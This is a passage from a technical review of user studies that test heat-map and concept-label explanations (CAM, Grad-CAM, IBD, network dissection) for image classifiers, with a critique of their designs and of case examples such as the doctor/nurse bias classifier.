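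The display showed each heat map as a mask of the 20 percent of pixels with the highest values. Each CAM or Grad-CAM explanation had one mask and no concept names, while each IBD or dissection explanation had up to four masks, each with a concept name such as "stove".

In the first experiment, both robots were the same network and differed only in the method of explanation. Zhou and colleagues collected 200 ratings from at least 40 workers for each network and pair of methods. On average, raters found IBD more reasonable than CAM, Grad-CAM and dissection. The paper reports no significance test, and the 200 ratings are not independent because only about 40 people gave them.

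The study compared each of the other three methods only with IBD, so it doesn't show how raters would have ranked those three against one another. The size of IBD's lead over each one can't establish that ranking, because raters may have preferred IBD for a different reason each time. For example, they might have preferred it to CAM for its extra pictures, and to dissection because its words fit the scene better.

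The two robots were the same network giving the same answer, so neither could be more reasonable than the other, and the ratings measure how the explanations came across. For a photograph of a locker room, one worker preferred IBD to dissection because it "explains more items that are usually in a locker room". That worker was comparing the words with locker rooms in general and could not check them against the network. When IBD was compared with CAM, one worker found CAM's single mask simpler and slightly more accurate, while another liked IBD for its additional pictures and details.

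The comparisons with CAM and Grad-CAM mix at least three differences: IBD showed more masks, only IBD named them, and the explanations themselves differed in quality. Showing IBD's masks without their names would have separated the effects of the first two. The comparison with dissection is cleaner because both methods showed several named masks. Their vocabularies may still have differed, since IBD used only objects and parts, while dissection can also name a unit after a colour or texture. Zhou and colleagues also designed the display used to compare their own method with the others.

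### Telling a stronger network from a weaker one

The question in the second experiment had a correct answer. Both robots now used the same explanation method. One was always ResNet-50, and the other was AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 or a copy of ResNet-50 with all its filters flipped left to right. Zhou and colleagues again used only photographs on which the two networks agreed.

Raters who saw IBD explanations judged ResNet-50 more trustworthy than AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and mostly rated it equal to its mirrored copy. IBD performed similarly to or marginally better than Grad-CAM on this task, and better than CAM. The comparison did not include network dissection.

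This design removes the advantage of extra pictures and words, and the mirrored copy is a useful control. But raters may have responded to accurate concept names rather than to a better network. The classifiers that supply IBD's concept names scored highest for ResNet-50, at 0.804, and lowest for AlexNet, at 0.625, so the strongest network also had the most accurate names. One worker chose ResNet-50 over ResNet-18 because it was closer on doors and had correctly marked a work surface. Accurate names reflect what a network's activations contain, but they don't show that the network used the named concepts to reach its answer.

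CAM's poorer result is also ambiguous. A worker who saw the CAMs of the two ResNets rated them equal and commented, "Same result via the same focus". If both networks did rely on the same region, the maps were faithful and the worker read them correctly.

### Grad-CAM's own rater studies

Selvaraju and colleagues had run a similar test of trust and a test of whether people can tell which class a visualization explains. In both, they showed raters the sharper Guided Grad-CAM images, not the plain heat maps that most applied papers print.

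The first study used photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 that contained exactly two kinds of object. Each of four methods produced a picture for each kind. The 43 workers had to say which of the two objects a picture depicted, without seeing the original photograph. There were 90 combinations of photograph and object, and each picture received nine ratings.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
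| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| Deconvolution, an older method that also traces scores back to pixels | 53.33% |
| Deconvolution combined with Grad-CAM | 60.37% |

Adding Grad-CAM improved both older methods, which supports the claim that it directs the picture towards the requested class. The gain of 16.79 points over guided backpropagation overstates the improvement, though, because guided backpropagation started below the 50% expected from guessing between two objects. Guided Grad-CAM ended 11 points above that level. With deconvolution the gain was 7 points. Researchers still use this kind of task. For *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants from 21 countries looked at heat maps for photographs with at least two objects and said which object the model was focusing on.

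In the second study, 54 workers compared VGG-16 with AlexNet. VGG-16 was the better classifier, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20. Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, and varied which network appeared first. Workers rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, where +1 meant VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable and +2 meant it seemed clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

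Raters could pick out the better network from single explanations. Guided backpropagation alone gave them most of that ability, even though its pictures barely change when the network's weights are random. VGG-16's pictures may simply have looked cleaner than AlexNet's. With only two networks, the study cannot separate reliability from any other visible difference between them. A third condition, with pictures from randomized copies of both networks, would have shown whether raters needed anything the networks had learned.

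### Whether people accept the names of units

To test network dissection's labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images for each unit of an AlexNet trained on Places, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. They first used labels that people had written for the same units in earlier research, and kept only the units for which raters agreed with those labels. They then tested the dissection labels for these units. A second group of raters judged the human-written labels again, and their rate of agreement gives a realistic upper limit for the dissection labels' score.

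The last column below multiplies the share of units that Bau and colleagues kept by the share of those whose dissection label raters accepted.

| Convolutional layer | Units kept | Human label accepted | Dissection label accepted | Accepted dissection labels as a share of all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% | 22% |
| Second | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% | 28% |
| Third | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% | 35% |
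| Fourth | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% | 40% |
| Fifth | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% | 54% |

Raters accepted 71 percent of the dissection labels in the fifth layer, 20 points below the rate for human descriptions, though Bau and colleagues call the two comparable. The 71 percent covers only units that people had been able to describe. Of all 256 units in that layer, about 138 had a dissection label that raters accepted.

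They attribute the weak result in the first layer to Broden, because its colours and textures match good descriptions for only a minority of units. A later study by Oikarinen and Weng fits that explanation, but it used different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive. They tested names from CLIP-Dissect, which has a much larger vocabulary, on up to 200 units in each of five layers of two ResNets, with three raters per unit. Raters agreed with the names on average, and the units in very early and very late layers were the easiest to explain.

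Asking raters whether they accept a label is a lenient test, because they see only the image patches that activate a unit most strongly. For one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer, network dissection chose the label "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". If the strongest patches all show crosswalks, raters will accept "crosswalk", even though "horizontal lines" may cover far more of what activates the unit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) instead uses crowd workers to estimate the correlation between a description and a unit's activations. Its charts mark correlations of 0.25 or more in green, the best of three colour bands, which suggests that even the better descriptions fit loosely.

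### How reliable the ratings are

Crowd ratings are quite noisy. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) asked workers to rate several descriptions of a unit and then choose the best one. In about a quarter of the responses, workers chose a description they had rated lower than another. The study discarded these responses, including 656 of 2,400 for a ResNet-50.

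Workers may also rate too generously. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had workers rate CLIP-Dissect's names for units in a ResNet-50 on a scale from 1 to 5. Four of the authors then rated a sample without knowing which model each unit came from. They gave an average of 3.30, compared with the workers' 3.68 for the same units. Both groups still rated the units of the authors' own model higher than those of the ResNet-50.

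A second task in that paper closely resembles the 2018 comparison. Oikarinen and colleagues compared their concept bottleneck model, which classifies an image from concept values alone, with an ordinary ResNet-50 whose units had names from CLIP-Dissect. Workers saw two lists of five concept names for the same correct answer, one from each model, and chose the more reasonable list. The concept bottleneck model was favoured in 64.2 percent of the ratings, and in 74.4 percent after the researchers removed every worker who had given a contradictory response.

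Oikarinen and colleagues also built a version of their model in which thousands of concepts contribute to each score. The five strongest concepts often explain 60 to 70 percent of a decision in the standard version, but only a few percent in this one. Raters had almost no preference between the two. The lists did not show how much of the score they left out, so raters had no good reason to prefer either. The raters in the 2018 study likewise saw IBD's strongest concepts but not the unnamed residual.

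When raters gave reasons for their choices, they selected "more relevant to the image" about 80 percent of the time, "more relevant to the prediction" 60 percent and "more informative" 30 percent. Raters could see the photograph but not the model, and their most common reason was about the photograph.

### Captions as a planted clue

Tests with a known answer show whether people learn anything true about the network. In one test, researchers trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written on it. The caption always named the object in some training sets and was random in others. To find out whether the networks used the picture, the caption or both, the researchers tested them on pictures without captions. A network that still classified these well had relied on the picture.

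Fifty Mechanical Turk workers then looked at pictures with their heat maps, four at a time, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one in 52 percent of cases, when guessing would have given 50. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, the networks relied much more on the picture than on the caption, but workers thought the caption mattered more to the network trained on correct captions.

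The workers saw heat maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which assign a value to every pixel. They did not see the coarser maps from CAM or Grad-CAM, which might have been easier or harder to read, so the 52 percent figure does not show how well people interpret those. The workers' confidence in an interpretation was no sign that it was right, which is a more general warning about how people read heat maps.

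### Spotting the network's mistakes

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested Grad-CAM and three methods built into the design of a network. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four heat maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and picked the one for the correct class. In a third task, they saw the same display but picked the class they thought the network had chosen. The display left out the class names so that participants had to rely on the maps.

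The table gives the results for Grad-CAM on the CUB bird photographs and on ImageNet. Guessing would give 25 percent in the second and third rows.

| Task | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the network's answer | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
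| Picked the network's answer | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Participants believed most of the classifier's answers, both right and wrong. If half the answers were right, participants would judge the bird answers correctly 52.6 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation tend to believe the answer that comes with it.

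When the network misclassified a bird, participants found its answer among the four maps 53.6 percent of the time, about twice the rate of guessing, but found the correct class only 26.4 percent of the time. The maps therefore carried some information about what the network had chosen but almost none about whether the choice was right. An accurate map of a wrong answer can look plausible, as with the rib mistaken for a nodule.

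Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether heat maps help people decide when to accept a classifier's answer. Their 320 lay participants saw photographs with a ResNet-34's answer and confidence, and accepted or rejected each answer. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class. The network had classified a third of the photographs correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The remaining third contained adversarial noise that misled it.

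| What participants saw besides the photograph and the answer | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Confidence and a map of the most prominent object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Confidence and three similar photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

The map in the third row came from a separate program that outlines the most prominent object without using the classifier. Participants did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM, so there is no sign that any help they got from a heat map came from information about the network.

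Nguyen and colleagues got their most favourable result for heat maps when they estimated how well people would judge the classifier's answers on ImageNet's ordinary mix of photographs, without the adversarial noise. A simple rule that accepts every answer above a fixed confidence would be right 80.79 percent of the time, people who saw only the confidence 84.79 percent, and people with the best heat map 88.77 percent. Heat maps did seem to help here, but all three kinds they tested, including the map that ignored the classifier, beat the simple rule by 6 to 8 points. Pointing at the main object may help people look at a photograph carefully, which is useful but doesn't explain the classifier.

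Nguyen and colleagues conclude that visual explanations made people's decisions about dog breeds worse. The drop was about one point and not statistically significant for Grad-CAM, but it was significant for similar photographs and for a heat-map method called extremal perturbation. Experts did not do well with Grad-CAM either. Five researchers who used it on ImageNet were right 68.00 percent of the time, compared with 76.67 percent for six who used similar photographs, though the groups are too small to support much of a conclusion about experts in general.

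### Predicting the network's answers

If people understand how a network works, they should be able to predict its answers to new photographs. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea in experiments with 1,150 participants. Each participant studied five photographs with the network's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the network's answers to seven new photographs without heat maps, and repeated the cycle twice. Hiding the heat maps during the test matters because participants could otherwise score perfectly with maps that gave away the answers without teaching them how the network works.

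The score, called utility, is the accuracy of people who trained with heat maps divided by the accuracy of people who trained without them. A value above 1 means the maps helped. The table uses the average accuracy over the three rounds.

| Task | Without heat maps | With Grad-CAM | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 82.5% | 1.34 |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 82.6% | 1.10 |
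| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 53.7% | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM was the best of six methods on the husky and wolf images. Colin and colleagues had trained this network on biased photographs so that it would decide by the background, such as snow or grass. Even a coarse map can show that the network's evidence lies outside the animal. The network had misclassified half of the examples, so participants could not succeed just by recognizing wolves. This result is strong evidence that a heat map can teach people something true and useful about a classifier.

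Grad-CAM's gain on the leaves was not statistically significant, although the gains of three other methods were. None of the six methods helped on the foxes. The network was a ResNet-50, for which Grad-CAM's last-layer map is exact apart from the ReLU, so faulty averaging of gradients cannot explain its failure on the foxes.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. Knowing that a network used a fox's ear doesn't help a rater who doesn't know which ear shape indicates which species. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heat maps were less useful when the regions were more alike. This pattern is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

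Colin and colleagues also gave one group maps of whatever stands out visually, computed without the network. Utility was 0.95 for huskies and wolves, 1.02 for leaves and 0.94 for foxes. They conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the point. The differences from 1 are small, and the score for leaves is above 1, so the data only weakly support that conclusion.

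Automatic scores did not predict which heat maps would help. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, faithfulness, measured by deleting the hottest pixels, was weakly and possibly negatively related to utility. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 on ImageNet between people's accuracy and the overlap of Grad-CAM maps with hand-drawn boxes (intersection over union), and a negligible correlation on dog breeds. Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship either.

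### Why a reasonable explanation may not help

Suppose a network answers "duck" whenever it detects water. One heat map marks the duck's body and another marks the water. Most raters would call the first map more reasonable because they would judge it by what they know about ducks, but it would mislead them about the network. If they then saw ten new photographs, five of ducks on water and five of ducks on grass, a rater who trusted the first map would predict "duck" every time and be right about the network's answer in five cases, while one who trusted the second would be right in all ten.

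A high rating for reasonableness doesn't show that an explanation is true or that it is complete enough to use. The fox maps were exact in the sense just described and may well have marked sensible places on the animal, but they left out the detail that people needed. Questions about trust have a similar weakness, because more trust is an improvement only when the classification is right. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated how strongly they agreed that an explanation made them trust the model's classification.

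*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) scores participants separately on naming the bird correctly and on naming the class the model chose. A person can recognize the bird and still fail to foresee the model's mistake. These two abilities are easier to confuse in other current studies. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants named the object in a photograph from the part that a heat map left visible, and Grad-CAM was one of the four methods tested. The test gave no method an advantage for revealing a larger area, a confound that the 2018 study avoided only for single masks. But success shows only that people can recognize the object from the visible part, and the network may have used something else.

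People also seem to value explanations for reasons beyond the help they provide. Across HIVE's studies, participants would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was more accurate by 6.2 percentage points in low-risk uses and 10.9 in high-risk ones. After the task, they rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 on a five-point scale. The rating fell to 3.5 when they learned how well they had done.

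Concept names might supply the "what" that heat maps lack, but none of these experiments tested whether the names from dissection or IBD help people predict a network's behavior. Colin and colleagues tested only heat maps, and Kim and colleagues left out methods that describe a whole network instead of a single answer. The closest evidence is a study cited by Colin and colleagues, which used synthetic images in which the features that biased the model were known. Neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped people find those features.

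## Single cases in which heat maps and concept labels tell different stories

A heat map and a list of concept names can conflict for the same photograph even when both are computed correctly. The map may mark a region that no unit's name describes, or a name may refer to something that isn't in the photograph. A unit with a sensible name may be responding to something else in this photograph, and the two methods may use different layers or cut-offs. Published papers contain examples of all of these. Only two of the five cases below, a classifier of doctors and nurses and a study of steel, include a test in which researchers changed something and measured whether the network behaved differently.

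### An elevator door that the words leave out

Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph that a VGG-16 trained on Places classified as "elevator door". The Grad-CAM map covered the door and a staircase depicted on paper. The text explanation, which lists the names of the units with the highest and lowest averaged gradients, did not include "door". The network did have units that respond to doors, but their IoU with the labelled doors in Broden was below 0.05, so Selvaraju and colleagues left their names out.

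The omission comes from the naming rule, not the network's computation. Suppose doors cover 1 percent of the counted pixels and a unit's mask covers 0.5 percent. To reach an IoU of 0.04, the threshold in network dissection's original rule, 11.5 percent of the mask must lie on doors. The stricter rule's threshold of 0.05 requires 14.3 percent. A unit with 13 percent would therefore be labeled a door detector under the original rule and left unlabeled under the stricter one, although its effect on the class score would be the same. Selvaraju and colleagues do not report the units' IoU scores, so it is unclear whether the original rule would have restored the word.

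The heat map is the better guide for this photograph, but it adds up all 512 units, so it cannot show that the door units produced the heat on the door. Switching those units off and measuring the score for "elevator door" would have tested this, but the paper reports no such test.

The same lists can also include words with no corresponding region in the image, such as "sky" for a photograph of a bookstore. Even a high-ranked word can lack a region, because the ranking ignores whether the unit was active. Printing each unit's activation map beside its name would expose these words, since their maps would be blank.

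### An airplane at a crosswalk

In their paper on Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), Zhou and colleagues show a photograph that VGG-16 and ResNet-18 both correctly classified as "crosswalk". For VGG-16, "airplane" was among the three concepts with the largest contributions. The heat map for this concept marked a region of the photograph, but the name did not fit the scene. ResNet-18's concepts were more relevant.

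Zhou and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 may have been right for the wrong reasons. Their formulas also allow a less interesting explanation. To find airplanes, IBD trains a classifier that computes

p = sigmoid(w·a + b)

where a is the list of activations in one cell, w the classifier's weights, b a constant, and sigmoid a function that turns any number into a probability. The decomposition keeps the direction of w, after centring and rescaling it, but drops b. Suppose w·a is 3 and b is −5. The total is −2, which gives a probability of 12 percent, so the classifier finds no airplane in that cell. The contribution to the class score depends only on the first part, which is positive. "Airplane" can therefore appear in an explanation even if IBD's own airplane classifier rejects every cell of the photograph.

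The direction may also respond to things other than airplanes. Many photographs of airplanes show tarmac with painted lines, and a classifier trained on them might learn to detect the lines as well. The label would then be accurate for most images in Broden but wrong for this image of a street.

Two simple checks could distinguish between these explanations. One is to read the classifier's full probability, including b. The other is to paint over the stripes and see whether the "airplane" contribution falls. Zhou and colleagues report neither check, so the example doesn't establish that VGG-16 confused crosswalks with airports.

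Later work tests whether named concepts matter to the prediction, but it tests whole sets of concepts. For a ResNet-50 trained on Places, Akash and colleagues report scores of 0.972 for restoring their named concepts and 0.880 for removing them, compared with 0.925 and 0.919 for the unnamed concepts of FACE. A method could score well on these tests and still list a wrong word for one photograph.

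### One card table and two wrong answers

Another photograph in the IBD paper, labeled "recreation room", shows a table covered with playing cards. ResNet-18 classified it as "art school", with hand, paper and drawing as the main concepts. VGG-16 classified it as "cafeteria", with table, chair and map. A plain heat map over the tabletop would fit either mistake. The concept names suggest that ResNet-18 mistook the cards for drawings, while VGG-16 relied more on the furniture.

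The comparison is weaker than it looks, because IBD selects concepts that reproduce the weights of the predicted class. For ResNet-18, it selected the concepts for "art school" without using this photograph, so "paper" and "drawing" may have been candidates for every image the network assigned to that class. The concept labels differ partly because the networks predicted different classes. Decomposing the score for "recreation room" in both networks would have been fairer, and might have shown what evidence for the correct answer each one lacked.

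The vocabulary may also have limited the choice of labels. Zhou and colleagues dropped concepts with fewer than 10 images, so there may have been no direction for playing cards. In that case, even a network that recognized the cards perfectly could have received the label "paper" or "map".

Two accurate networks can also rely on different parts of the same image. In *Deep Visual City Recognition Visualization*, a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18 distinguished Tokyo from Pittsburgh with accuracies of 99.98 and 99.96 percent. On a scale from 0 to 1, their Grad-CAM maps differed by an average of 0.43 per pixel. Even maps from two training runs of the same VGG-11 differed by 0.27. If a heat map comes from one network and the concept names from another, a mismatch between them is weak evidence about the methods.

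### Face, hair or gender

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 image search results for each word. It classified 82 percent of photographs correctly in a test set balanced between men and women. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women.

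They then added images of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network reached 90 percent accuracy. In the examples they show, its heat maps highlighted a doctor's white coat and stethoscope and a nurse's short sleeves.

The counts and accuracies support the gender explanation better than the maps do. A rule that calls every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right for 85.5 percent of the search results, but for only 50 percent of a balanced test set. The first network scored 82 percent on the balanced set, so it must have used other evidence as well. The pattern of its errors and the gain from rebalancing suggest that gender still played a part. However, the gain comes from a single retraining, the paper gives no separate accuracies for men and women, and the new photographs may have differed in other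 ways, such as their backgrounds.

A heat map over someone's head cannot show whether the network responded to face, hair or gender. The region also contains any glasses, make-up and headwear. A network that responded only to long hair would produce the same map as one that responded to facial features, but the two would classify a female doctor with short hair differently. Concept labels might have narrowed this down, but Selvaraju and colleagues did not label this network's units.

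Covering parts of the face doesn't answer the question either. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) describes an earlier study that tried this and found the nose region important, but could hardly separate the aspects of identity. A better test compares people who differ in one attribute and share another. In *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022), the CAMs of a second network highlighted the area of visible hair as a possible source of bias in a gender classifier. The classifier did worse on men with more visible hair than on men with less, a gap that gender cannot explain.

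*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (Tong and Kagal, 2020) repeated the doctor and nurse experiment with controlled amounts of bias. Tong and Kagal trained five AlexNets, each on images in which the share of men among the doctors equalled the share of women among the nurses, and varied that share between networks. For each network they inspected 200 Grad-CAM maps and counted those that highlighted the face, head, hair or headwear typical of one gender. The accuracy gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between the groups favoured in the training images and the other groups.

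| Men to women among training doctors | Accuracy gap, points | Maps marking the head, out of 200 | Wrong answers among those maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only men | 19.4 | 38 | 19 |
| 3 to 1 | 3.7 | 40 | 13 |
| Equal | 2.0 | 32 | 7 |
| 1 to 3 | 9.2 | 36 | 8 |
| Only women | 25.9 | 38 | 14 |

For the balanced network, the paper's group accuracies give a gap of 4.0 points instead of 2.0, which doesn't affect the comparison. The balanced network's maps marked the head almost as often as those of the most biased networks. If a map is equally likely to come from the balanced network or the one trained only on male doctors, seeing that it marks the head raises the probability that it comes from the biased network only from 50 to 54 percent.

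Heat maps are more informative when the network's answer is wrong than when it is right. For the network whose training images of doctors showed only men, 7 of the 8 heat maps that marked a female doctor's head came with a wrong answer, compared with 1 of 6 for the balanced network. But a researcher has to know each person's gender to sort the errors this way, and could then compare accuracy for men and women directly, without heat maps. Tong and Kagal conclude that explanations are worse than this comparison for estimating how biased a network is.

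Their design may make the maps look less useful than they are, because they kept the convolutional layers fixed. All five networks therefore had the same activation maps for a given photograph, and their Grad-CAM maps could differ only in how they weighted the units. Training the whole network might produce larger differences between the maps.

Some attributes have no region of their own. Tong and Kagal also trained a network to tell basketball players from volleyball players, using training images that linked basketball to men and to red jerseys. Most heat maps marked the jersey and shorts, a region that contains the colour but also the number and the cut of the shirt. Poor lighting or low image quality affects the whole picture, so a heat map can't isolate it.

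### Steel under both methods

In *A deep learning approach for complex microstructure inference*, Durmaz, Müller and colleagues (2021) applied Grad-CAM and network dissection to the same network, which looked for lath-shaped bainite, a constituent of steel with a fine, elongated structure, in microscope images. They trained two versions of U-Net, a convolutional design that assigns a class to every pixel, on about 50 light-microscope or 30 electron-microscope images. Accuracy was around 90 percent, similar to the agreement between experts who work from the same kind of image.

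Grad-CAM needs a single class score, so Durmaz and colleagues averaged the network's output over the whole image. The resulting map shows which regions contributed to the average score for a class, but does not explain why the network classified a particular pixel as bainite.

The maps also depended on the layer. For the background class (everything except lath-shaped bainite), one layer's map highlighted the points where several grain boundaries meet. Near the output, the standard U-Net's map highlighted the grain boundaries, while the map from the U-Net built on VGG-16 highlighted the grains themselves. Selvaraju and colleagues had seen a similar effect in a 200-layer ResNet, whose maps changed little between most neighbouring layers but more where the grid size changed.

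Durmaz and colleagues showed three units of the standard U-Net in their network dissection. One responded to carbon-rich particles and elongated grain boundaries, another to lath-shaped particles, and the third to the area of larger grains. These descriptions do not contradict the Grad-CAM maps, because a single unit may respond to something that hardly affects the network's output.

The procedure also differed from the original network dissection. Durmaz and colleagues kept the highest 1 percent of each activation map. If they applied this cut-off to each image separately, as their description suggests, every mask has the same area, even in images where the unit barely responded. They describe no concept dictionary and no IoU scores, so they appear to have chosen the names themselves by looking at the masks. Specialists may well describe steel better than Broden's everyday vocabulary, but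 nobody measured whether the descriptions hold for other images.

Durmaz and colleagues call their Grad-CAM observations qualitative, and conclude that the network relies on plausible features, such as parallel rows of carbide particles. In a more direct test, they trained networks on small crops, which can contain only a few parallel rows. With crops 8.1 micrometres wide, the IoU between the network's output and the experts' annotations fell by less than 2 points when they tested on whole images. They infer that either a few parallel rows are enough, or the network adapts and uses features at shorter range. If the network does adapt, the parallel pattern matters less than the heat maps suggest.

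*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters*, a newer neuroscience study, uses network dissection to label voxels, the small volumes of tissue that a brain scan measures. The researchers trained networks to predict brain responses to images, then found the concepts that best matched each voxel's predicted response to scene photographs the participants had not seen. The labels therefore describe the model of the voxel. Confirming them for the brain itself would require scanning people while they view new images of those concepts.

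### How much a chosen example can prove

The elevator door example is enough to prove that a text explanation can omit the object under the heat map, but one example can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Even if a mismatch occurs in only 1 percent of photographs, a researcher who looks through 300 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Selvaraju and colleagues present 16 photographs with text explanations, 10 as successes and 6 as failures. They do not say they chose the photographs at random, so 6 in 16 is not an estimate of the failure rate. For the IBD examples, Zhou and colleagues selected three photographs that both networks had classified correctly. VGG-16's explanation looked wrong for two of them, but three selected photographs cannot show how often VGG-16 is right for the wrong reasons.

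An example can still suggest what to measure. The heat maps of doctors and nurses led Selvaraju and colleagues to count the men and women in their training images, and that count could have shown no imbalance.
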